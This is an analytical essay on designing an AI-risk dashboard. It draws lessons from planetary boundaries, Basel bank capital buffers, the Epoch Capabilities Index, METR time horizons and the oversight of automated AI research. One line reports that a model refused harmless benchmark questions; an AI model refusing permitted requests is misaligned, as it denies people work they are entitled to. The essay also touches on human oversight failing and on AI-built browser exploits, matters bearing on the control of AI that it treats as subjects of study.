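Many critics begin with the lack of global tipping points for some of the processes. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012), Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, argued that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point. The effects of these six are mostly local or regional, so they considered a global limit arbitrary. In *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* (2013), Barry Brook and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about land ecosystems. Ecosystems on different continents respond differently to pressure and are only weakly linked, so many local collapses would probably add up to gradual global change.

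Rockström and colleagues had already accepted part of this. In their 2009 table of boundaries, they described a global threshold for land use as unlikely. They included processes like this because damage to them weakens the planet's ability to absorb other shocks. Forests take up carbon, for instance, so clearing them pushes the climate closer to its own tipping points. In 2015, Steffen and colleagues repeated that a boundary is not a tipping point, and that even where a tipping point probably exists, the boundary is set well before it.

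This reply is sound, but several of the boundaries are still like the lake without a tipping point, where the limit expresses how much damage people will accept. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* treats the danger of climate tipping points as beyond dispute but describes a long-running debate over whether the concept applies to global biodiversity at all. The scientists' public materials blur this difference. The glossary in the *Planetary Health Check 2025* defines boundaries as "thresholds", and its charts use the same green, yellow and red for all of them.

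In *Thresholds risk prolonged degradation* (2009), the American biogeochemist William Schlesinger argued that managing by thresholds lets slow, diffuse damage continue until the limit is close. The defence is that the boundary includes a buffer that gives society time to notice warning signs and react. But a buffer helps only if the limit is in the right place. In 2015 a government could have read the freshwater figures as permission to use another 1,400 cubic kilometres a year, an increase of more than half, but on the measure scientists now use, fresh water is over the limit.

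Aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, support Schlesinger's case even better. Steffen and colleagues attribute about 7.2 million deaths a year to them. Yet aerosols are one of the two processes still within their boundaries, because the limit concerns their effect on the planet's circulation and rainfall, not on people's lungs. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that the global figure can mask unsafe levels in some regions. Globaïa's 2026 data put South Asia at 0.32, above the regional limit of 0.25 that Steffen and colleagues proposed, even though the global value is within the boundary. One remedy is to publish a goal next to each limit, as Steffen and colleagues did for extinctions.

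The biodiversity boundary drew the harshest criticism. In "Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity: Implausible Science, Pernicious Policies" (2018), José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued that the limit was arbitrary, with no evidence of a global threshold behind it, and that it would harm conservation by suggesting that losses matter only beyond a certain point. Rockström and others replied the same year that the framework does not depend on a global tipping point for biodiversity, and that its boundaries mark rising risk.

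Montoya and his co-authors have the stronger argument about the number itself. Besides the extinction rate, the 2015 version used an index that compares the abundance of wild species with pre-industrial times. It set the limit at 90 per cent, with a zone of uncertainty down to 30 per cent, and had data only for southern Africa. By 2025, the share of plant growth that people appropriate had replaced this index. However, the conclusion that humanity is outside the limit is much more secure than the limit itself. Estimates of the current extinction rate run from 100 to 1,000 extinctions per million species-years, so humanity would still be far outside a limit five times as high. It is harder to judge whether the policy harm is real, because the framework's supporters present it as an addition to local conservation, not a substitute.

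Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim objected in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (2020) that the limits contain value choices about acceptable risk, and that the people who make those choices do not represent the people affected by them. The 2009 paper supports the second point, since everyone who wrote it worked in Europe, the United States or Australia. Steffen and colleagues responded to an earlier form of this concern by leaving equity out of the framework. They held that the framework describes risk and that how societies should develop is a political decision.

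In 2023 the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists, published "safe and just" boundaries for five of the nine areas. As Sakschewski and colleagues summarise them, the safe limit for global warming is 1.5°C, which is meant to avoid irreversible changes to the planet. The just limit is 1.0°C, because vulnerable communities already suffer severe harm below 1.5°C. The commission also set minimum levels of access to what people need for a dignified life. Publishing both limits makes the value choice visible, because readers can see that the just limit is half a degree lower to protect vulnerable communities. Experts still make that choice, since they set both limits.

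### Could AI have boundaries?

*Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes planetary boundaries as one accepted way of thinking about existential risks, which raises the question of whether the method would work for AI. The method needs a reference state and control variables.

The reference state for the planet is the Holocene. Steffen and colleagues call it the only state of the Earth that we know can support modern societies, and ice cores and other records show what it was like. AI has no comparable reference state. The obvious candidate is the period before capable AI agents, but it shows only that society can manage without such agents, not how many it can safely use. A more modest option is to take a separate reference for each indicator from human practice. For instance, a dashboard could compare the rate of security flaws in AI-written software with the rate in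 human-written software. This would show whether AI had made things worse, but it would assume that the old rate was acceptable. A reference state also doesn't have to be the goal. For example, the hope expressed in *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* is for a stable planet that is warmer than it was in the Holocene.

Control variables for AI are easier to find than limits for them. The computing power used to train a model is measurable and has a true zero, and the European Union's AI Act by default places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers keep getting more capability from the same computing power, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Task length is closer to what people worry about, but nobody knows at what length human oversight would fail, and there is nothing like the ice record to estimate it from.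 The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies also rest largely on judgement.

Speed makes the buffer harder to set as well. Carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in 1987 and has since risen by about 2 ppm a year, so the 100 ppm between the boundary and the high-risk line amount to roughly 50 years of warning. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals needs a much wider buffer:

limit = danger level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

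If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every six months and society needs two years to respond to a warning, the limit must be a sixteenth of the danger level. If oversight failed at tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work, the limit would have to be 10 hours, and METR's current figure of 17 hours would already be past it. These inputs are invented, but the formula shows that a slower response or faster growth requires a much lower limit.

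The boundary most useful for AI may be the one for synthetic substances, known as novel entities. Most of these substances did not exist in the Holocene, so past conditions give little guidance on what amount is safe. Steffen and colleagues cite chlorofluorocarbons, useful chemicals that people thought harmless until they damaged the ozone layer. They also list three conditions that make a chemical a planetary threat: it has an unknown disruptive effect, people discover the effect only once it is global, and they cannot easily reverse it. In 2015 the researchers could not define a control variable for this boundary. The current one is the share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing, and its limit is zero.

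A similar limit for AI, on the share of models released without adequate safety testing, would need an agreed definition of adequate testing, but not a Holocene-like baseline or a known tipping point. The planetary version shows another weakness. Sakschewski and colleagues record the boundary as crossed without giving a figure, and they propose new indicators that researchers could measure. Without a figure, nobody can tell whether a share above the limit of zero is falling. An AI dashboard that used this limit should therefore publish the share itself, so that readers could see a fall from 60 to 20 per cent even though both figures are over the limit.

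## How bank capital rules tie a growth measure to a safety margin

Since 2010, bank regulators have had an agreed formula that converts a measure of excess lending into the size of the safety margin that banks should hold. Planetary boundaries, by contrast, mark where danger may begin, but nobody has to act when a reading crosses one. Economists have also tested the lending measure against decades of financial crises, which makes it a useful precedent for a paired dashboard.

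A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, through shares and retained profits. When borrowers default, the owners bear the losses first, so more capital protects depositors better. Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts a bank's loans and investments more heavily the riskier they are. The countercyclical capital buffer is an extra requirement that national authorities raise during credit booms. In a crisis they lower it so banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

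### From lending to required capital

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the formula. The committee, which writes international standards for bank regulation, starts from everything that households and non-financial companies have borrowed, from any source. It divides this by gross domestic product (GDP) and subtracts the ratio's long-run trend:

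credit-to-GDP gap = 100 × credit / GDP − trend

The trend comes from the Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool that draws a line through the data, balancing closeness to the data against changes in slope. A parameter called lambda sets how much weight smoothness gets. Economists who study business cycles use 1,600 for quarterly data, but the committee uses 400,000, which suits credit cycles about four times as long as business cycles. Each quarter's trend uses only the data up to that quarter.

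The guide then converts the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

- gap of 2 percentage points or less: no buffer
- gap between 2 and 10: buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8
- gap of 10 or more: buffer = 2.5

A gap of 6 is halfway between the thresholds, so the buffer is 2.5 × 4 / 8 = 1.25 per cent.

The gap is measured in percentage points of GDP and the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The formula converts one into the other, so that between the thresholds, each extra point of gap requires about 0.31 points of capital.

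The committee's figures for the United Kingdom show how the guide would have worked before the financial crisis, which the committee says began there in the third quarter of 2007. The last column applies the formula to the committee's data.

| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio (%) | Trend (%) | Gap (points) | Buffer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25 |
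| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31 |
| 2006 Q2 | 139.1 | 129.4 | 9.7 | 2.41 |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.50 |
| 2009 Q2 | 170.7 | 149.7 | 21.0 | 2.50 |

The gap passed the lower threshold three years before the crisis. But banks need time to raise capital, so authorities announce increases up to 12 months ahead. With a full year's notice, the reading for the second quarter of 2006 would have set the requirement at 2.41 per cent a year later, just before the crisis. If the data had arrived one quarter later, the requirement would have been only 1.31 per cent. Slow data can make the safety margin much smaller when the growth measure is rising quickly.

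### Misses and false alarms

The committee wanted a lower threshold that the gap would cross at least two to three years before a crisis, but not in normal times. It wanted an upper threshold that the gap would reach before major crises. Setting either threshold lower catches more crises but also gives more false alarms.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, measured this trade-off. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compiled 49 banking crises in 36 countries and compared possible warning indicators. They counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed within three years and as a false alarm if none did, and they left out the two years after each crisis began. They then calculated

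noise-to-signal ratio = share of calm quarters with a false alarm / share of crises with a correct signal

A lower ratio is better. They had enough data to test the credit-to-GDP gap on 36 of the crises.

| Threshold for the gap | Crises signalled | Calm quarters with a false alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 43% |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 28% |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 16% |
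| 12 | 53% | 8% | 14% |
| 14 | 42% | 5% | 13% |

The ratio keeps falling as the threshold rises, so minimising it alone would favour a threshold that misses most crises. Drehmann and his co-authors therefore required an indicator to signal at least two thirds of crises, which made 10 the best threshold. With a minimum of three quarters, the best threshold in the table would be 6, and with a minimum of half it would be 12. The researchers report that their main conclusions hold with either minimum, so the choice of indicator is fairly robust. The best threshold, however, depends on how much worse it is to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm.

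Suppose a country has a crisis every 20 years. Excluding the three years before each crisis and the two years after it starts leaves 15 calm years. A threshold of 10 gives false alarms for about 1.7 of those years, and a threshold of 2 gives them for 5.7. The lower threshold catches 22 more crises in every 100, so it adds roughly 18 years of false alarms for each extra crisis caught. The committee's sloping schedule avoids an all-or-nothing choice by requiring only a little capital when the signal is weak.

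No other indicator in the full data had as low a noise-to-signal ratio while signalling two thirds of crises. The lowest ratio for GDP growth was 60 per cent. Bank losses did worse, with a ratio above 70 per cent, because they are low throughout good times, whether or not a dangerous boom is under way. Counts of AI incidents, which are also lagging indicators, could have the same weakness.

The gap also misses crises that start abroad. In Germany it averaged −11 in the year before the 2007 crisis, yet German banks suffered heavy losses, largely on foreign lending. Basel III, the international agreement that includes the buffer, partly deals with this by basing each bank's requirement on the buffer rates in all the countries where it lends.

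### Disputes over the gap

The credit-to-GDP gap may be hard to measure reliably in real time. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011), a paper by two US Federal Reserve economists, compared the US gap as it would have looked each quarter with the gap calculated later from the full data. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from changes in the estimated trend, and little came from corrections to the credit and GDP figures. When credit rises sharply, it takes later data to tell a boom from a lasting change.

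Edge and Meisenzahl tried several ways of estimating the trend. When the real-time gap was in the top tenth of its historical range, the final gap was also in its top tenth at most 40 per cent of the time. Several methods would have triggered a buffer between 2001 and 2003 that the later data did not justify. In mid-2003, a buffer of 2 per cent could have left American banks up to $67 billion short of the capital they wanted. Edge and Meisenzahl cite an estimate that each dollar of shortfall cuts lending by $1.86, so a $67 billion shortfall would have cut lending by about $125 billion.

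Drehmann and colleagues replied that policymakers can never have future data, so the real-time gap should be judged by whether it predicts crises. They repeated their test with a trend that used the full data, and its best noise-to-signal ratio was 17 per cent, against 16 per cent for the real-time version, so later data changed the gap without improving its warnings. The apparent false alarms of 2001 to 2003 may also have been early rather than false, because in the committee's data the annual average of the American gap stayed above 7 from 2001 until the crisis of 2007. Even so, banks and borrowers would have borne the cost of four to six years of extra caution.

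A second dispute is over how the formula behaves in recessions. Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, found that the credit-to-GDP gap tended to be high when GDP growth was low in six of the seven large economies they studied, although the result for individual countries varied with the data used. They put Britain's gap at 29.9 points in 2009, during its deepest recession in decades, so the formula would have required the full buffer just when banks needed to use it. The gap can stay high in a recession partly because companies in trouble draw on credit they have already arranged, and partly because GDP, the ratio's denominator, also falls. In the second quarter of 2009, British credit fell by 1.4 per cent and GDP fell by 1.1 per cent, so the ratio barely moved.

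Repullo and Saurina preferred a rule based on GDP growth, which would raise capital requirements in expansions and lower them in recessions. Drehmann and his co-authors answered that the buffer exists to protect banks from credit booms, not to smooth the economy, and that the credit cycle differs from the business cycle. In more than half of the recessions in their data, credit kept growing even after adjusting for inflation. They accepted that the credit-to-GDP gap falls too slowly to indicate when to release the buffer. However, none of the economic or banking indicators they tried signalled even half of crises as they began. The extra interest that investors demand on risky corporate bonds signalled three of four crises, but it also gave false alarms in roughly the same share of calm periods.

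The credit-to-GDP gap is a good guide to when regulators should build up the countercyclical capital buffer, but a poor guide to when they should release it. An AI dashboard might likewise need one indicator for when to increase oversight and another for when it is safe to relax it.

The third dispute is about the filter. In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, Hamilton (2018) argued that the filter creates patterns that are not in the underlying data and treats the end of a series differently from the middle. He proposed predicting each value from four consecutive earlier ones and using the prediction error as the gap. In a comment on the paper, Moura (2024) found that the two methods give very similar cycles in Hamilton's own example and that Hamilton's trend has a built-in lag.

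Drehmann and Yetman (2018), in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, agreed with Hamilton's criticisms in principle but treated the choice of gap as an empirical question. They compared several gaps across 42 economies and 34 crises, and none beat the committee's. Hamilton's method, applied to each country separately with only the data available at the time, generally did not predict crises significantly better than chance. In a follow-up BIS study, *Which credit gap is better at predicting financial crises?* (2020), which used the same coefficients for every country, Hamilton's method did better than the committee's gap. The improvement was equivalent to about one fewer wrong call in ten years.

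The five-year change in the credit ratio, which anyone can calculate by subtraction, predicted crises about as well as the filtered gap. This weakens the case both for and against the filter.

### Judgement and a standing buffer

The committee intended authorities to use judgment in applying the formula. They must calculate and publish the guide, but they may set a different buffer if they explain why. Repullo and Saurina doubted that this discretion would work well in a downturn, because supervisors who fear bank failures will be reluctant to lower capital requirements and will probably lower them too little and too late.

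European authorities have used their discretion freely. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that the authorities' decisions follow neither the Basel guide nor the indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. They also calculated that, if authorities had applied the guide before the 2007–2008 crisis, European banks would have had enough capital to cover the €240 billion that governments spent supporting them. This is weaker evidence for the guide than it seems, because the Basel Committee chose the guide's thresholds in 2010 with that crisis among its examples.

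A growing number of authorities require banks to hold some countercyclical buffer in normal times. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) describes this as keeping the buffer above zero when risks are "neither subdued nor elevated". By January 2025, 17 of the 30 European Economic Area countries had adopted the approach, according to Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers*.

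The main reason for the change is that regulators can release only capital that banks already hold. If regulators wait for a clear signal and then give banks a year's notice, a crisis may come before the buffer is in place. A standing buffer also covers shocks that no credit boom precedes, such as a pandemic. It costs something in calm years, but the authorities that use it do not expect it to raise requirements at the peak of the cycle. They are mostly building the same buffer earlier.

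### Calibration without catastrophes

AI has no comparable record of past catastrophes for calibrating a threshold, and even the banking record leaves considerable uncertainty. A threshold of 10 signalled 24 of 36 crises. If those crises were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 50 to 80 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because several of the crises belonged to the same global collapse in 2007 and 2008.

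The method fails if no catastrophe has occurred, because researchers could count false alarms but not misses. Every warning so far would look false, and anyone who adjusted the threshold to fit that record would raise it until the warnings stopped.

There are enough smaller AI incidents for researchers to test which indicators rise before them, but an indicator that predicts minor failures may not predict a catastrophe. Bank regulators, by contrast, could calibrate on the kind of event they wanted to prevent, using separate histories from dozens of countries.

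Measuring growth against its own trend would also work badly for AI. The British trend in the table rose by 27 points between late 2004 and mid-2009, so the boom itself raised the benchmark regulators would have judged it against. Suppose the length of task AI can complete doubles every six months, and a dashboard compares the logarithm of that length with its trend. The gap stays at zero as long as the doubling continues at that rate, even though task length quadruples every year. The gap would show only whether progress had sped up or slowed down, so the dashboard would also need to show the level.

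The standing buffer is easier to adapt because it does not require anyone to predict a crisis. An AI company could keep more trained reviewers than its routine checks require and move them to an incident when one occurs. With no past catastrophes to learn from, the company would still have to judge how many spare reviewers to keep, but they would be in place before any indicator showed a problem.

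## How the Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI, and what it leaves out

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike bank lending, which regulators can measure in money. Epoch AI constructs a unit with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability.

An ordinary average of benchmark scores would not work, because few models take the same set of tests. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks also tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no useful test in common.

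### One scale from many tests

The index borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. In the version that Epoch AI uses, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A logistic curve links them to the score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

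The index can place different tests on one scale because some models take several of them. Suppose an old model takes only an easy test, a new model takes only a hard test, and both score 50 per cent. A third model takes both tests and scores 88 per cent on the easy one and 12 per cent on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the third model is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 20 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 40 points harder, and the new model is 40 points more capable than the old one.

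Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, with a range of plausible values for each. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch's example uses two benchmarks, WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. The table applies the formula to both and shows the scores the curve predicts for a model at each level, not actual results.

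| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 23% | 4% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates the first two models sharply but barely distinguishes the last two. Using the same curve to infer capability from scores shows why a saturated test is a poor guide. On ARC-AGI, scoring 52 per cent instead of 50 implies 0.4 more points of capability, but scoring 99 per cent instead of 97 implies 5.3 more. A few faulty questions could produce that 5.3-point difference, which is larger than the gap between the last two models in the table.

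The formula also determines how much weight each benchmark gets, whereas the designers of the Human Development Index had to choose their weights. If two benchmarks are equally noisy, each one's influence on a model's estimated capability is roughly proportional to *α*² × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the expected score. The weights therefore change automatically as models improve. ARC-AGI counts almost six times as much as WeirdML for a model at 150, but only a fifth as much for a model at 174. But Epoch chooses the benchmarks, and a skill that none of them tests gets no weight.

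*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that a single number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and uses one mainly for simplicity. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at reading images can therefore get the same score as a model with more even abilities.

### What a point means

The latest record dates from November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it. Epoch estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a five-point gain takes about four months.

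Small leads on the index are uncertain. Under the statistical method that Epoch adopted in November, GPT-6 Astra has a 72 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The new method changed most recent models' scores by only about a point.

Each additional point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by e^*α*, which is 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. A point doesn't directly measure effects on society, and Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. No score marks the level at which a model can do a particular job or becomes dangerous.

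Epoch's tests on its own work show that a model can score high on the index and still fall short of an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, on which six models could not yet replace Epoch's staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a test of six models, including the two at the top of the index, where the record was 174. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

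Even a change in the index's growth rate needs careful interpretation. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Developers can also publish only their best results, a problem Epoch reduces by running many tests itself. They can optimise for particular benchmarks too, and Epoch acknowledges that this may lead it to overestimate some models.

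### Measuring capability in hours

METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50 per cent horizon is the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, so a 10-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 10 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs agents on the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

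chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's curve with the logarithm of hours in place of points. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by human working time, while Epoch infers it from AI models' scores.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If *β* were 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of about 10 minutes. METR publishes the 50 and 80 per cent horizons but not the 99 per cent one, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

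A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of about the same length as its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal multiples of human task time also represent unequal steps in difficulty for AI, so time horizons do not measure capability on a ratio scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

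### Why capability is getting harder to measure

METR's tasks have begun to saturate too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cited an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR's staff had to guess the human time for more of them.

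With so few informative tasks, the analyst's choices matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated horizons more for recent models than for earlier ones. The correction cut some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, a limit that its 17-hour figure, quoted earlier, slightly exceeds.

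The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A paired dashboard can therefore use the trend with some confidence, but a threshold set at a particular number of hours is much less reliable.

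In November, METR extended the measure. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the capabilities useful for AI research and development were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

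Adding longer tasks restores room at the top of the scale, but human experts then need days or weeks to set each task's difficulty. More money could solve that problem. Open-ended tasks are closer to real work, but no program can mark them, so the result depends on the judges however much funding is available.

### Peak and reliable performance

Most benchmarks give credit for a correct answer on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models.

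The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. On that score, the same five models averaged 86 per cent.

The difference is mostly arithmetic. A model that answers a question correctly on five of six tries scores 83 per cent on a single try. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries leave out the wrong answer, so the chance that all four are correct is 33 per cent. One such question reduces the score for its whole family to 33 per cent, even if the model never fails on the other three.

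Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are level on the capability index but far apart on this one, where Astra came first with 92.4 per cent and Fable came ninth with 73.7 per cent. Fable refused to answer a few harmless questions, but that explains only a small part of the gap. About three quarters of all the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, so the gap might matter little for an agent that works only with text.

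Two features of the exam limit what we can conclude from it about reliability in general. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary tasks. And on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which is a lack of ability rather than inconsistency.

The exam also cannot show that people are more reliable than models. Individual people answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody asked them to repeat the test.

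Reliability matters most in long tasks. If a task requires 100 correct steps and an agent has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will complete the task only about 37 per cent of the time. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes will do better, but a benchmark of single answers does not measure that skill.

### Deployment is a separate measure

The amount of oversight a model needs depends partly on how widely it is used. A weak model used in every office may need a great deal, while a capable one needs none if nobody uses it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as three separate stages, each with its own indicators. The common measures of deployment can differ widely even when all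 of them are accurate.

Suppose an economy has 10 firms with 1,000 workers each and 90 firms with 10 workers each. All the large firms and 10 of the small ones use AI. Business adoption is then 20 per cent, but those firms employ 93 per cent of workers. If half of their staff use AI at least occasionally and a tenth use it every day, workplace use is 46 per cent counting all users and 9 per cent counting only daily users. A chatbot company's count of weekly users would be different again, since it would include people at home and leave out agents that run unattended.

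How often people use AI can also change while the number of users stays the same. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. A survey that asked only whether people use AI would miss anyone who moved from monthly to daily use. The same newsletter's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. This is the number that the available computers could support, and people may use far fewer.

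Agents may work less independently in practice than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares benchmark estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times the task length in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converts ECI scores into METR hours. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, that rule gives Claude Fable 5.2 about 64 hours, well beyond what METR's older tasks could measure reliably. But Naam's comparison also fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

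Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. At the upper end, coding activity per release more than doubled. A dashboard that measured deployment by releases would therefore understate the work facing code reviewers, while one that used coding activity would overstate how much new software reaches the public.

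### Which load measures suit which risks

For deliberate misuse, peak capability is the better measure, because an attacker can keep trying. A method that works one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Cost and access matter as well. Bogaart and colleagues report that in an experiment GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mantell and Stewart put the best downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A dashboard could therefore chart the cost of a successful attack with a freely available model, which can keep falling even if the highest capability score does not rise.

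Accidents depend on reliability and volume together:

expected failures = number of uses × failure rate

If a hospital system handles 1 million AI-assisted decisions a year and 2 per cent are wrong, someone has to catch 20,000 errors. If use grows to 5 million decisions and the error rate halves, there are 50,000 errors to catch, two and a half times as many. Neither a capability index nor a count of users alone would show this increase.

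A dashboard needs measures of delegated work to monitor the risk that people lose track of what agents do. These could include how many hours each unsupervised task would have taken a person and how many such tasks run at once. METR's horizon gives an idea of what people might soon delegate, and company records could show what they already delegate. The two belong in separate panels because, judging by Naam's figures, they can differ more than thirtyfold.

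Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on AI capability, but basing responses to job effects on observed changes in the labour market, such as displacement and productivity. The approaches differ because employers have to adopt AI and reorganise work before most jobs change, which gives governments data to act on, whereas a new ability to attack computer networks can be dangerous as soon as one person has access to it.

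## Automated research and its oversight inside AI companies

AI companies increasingly use their own models for the research that produces the next ones. If this speeds up research, capability grows faster and people have more AI-generated work to check. The companies hold most of the data that could show whether people are keeping up with that checking, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to measure and release.

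### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposed 14 metrics to track how far AI has automated AI research and development (R&D) and how this affects oversight. It defines oversight of research as the extent to which people understand the process and exercise informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors.

Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which depends on expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much people actually carry out. The gap is then

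oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula does not include review capacity because a company may not use all of it, whether to save money or through negligence. A company might have enough engineers to review 1,000 AI-written changes a week but review only 400 because it is rushing to release a model. A dashboard that counted engineers would not show this shortfall.

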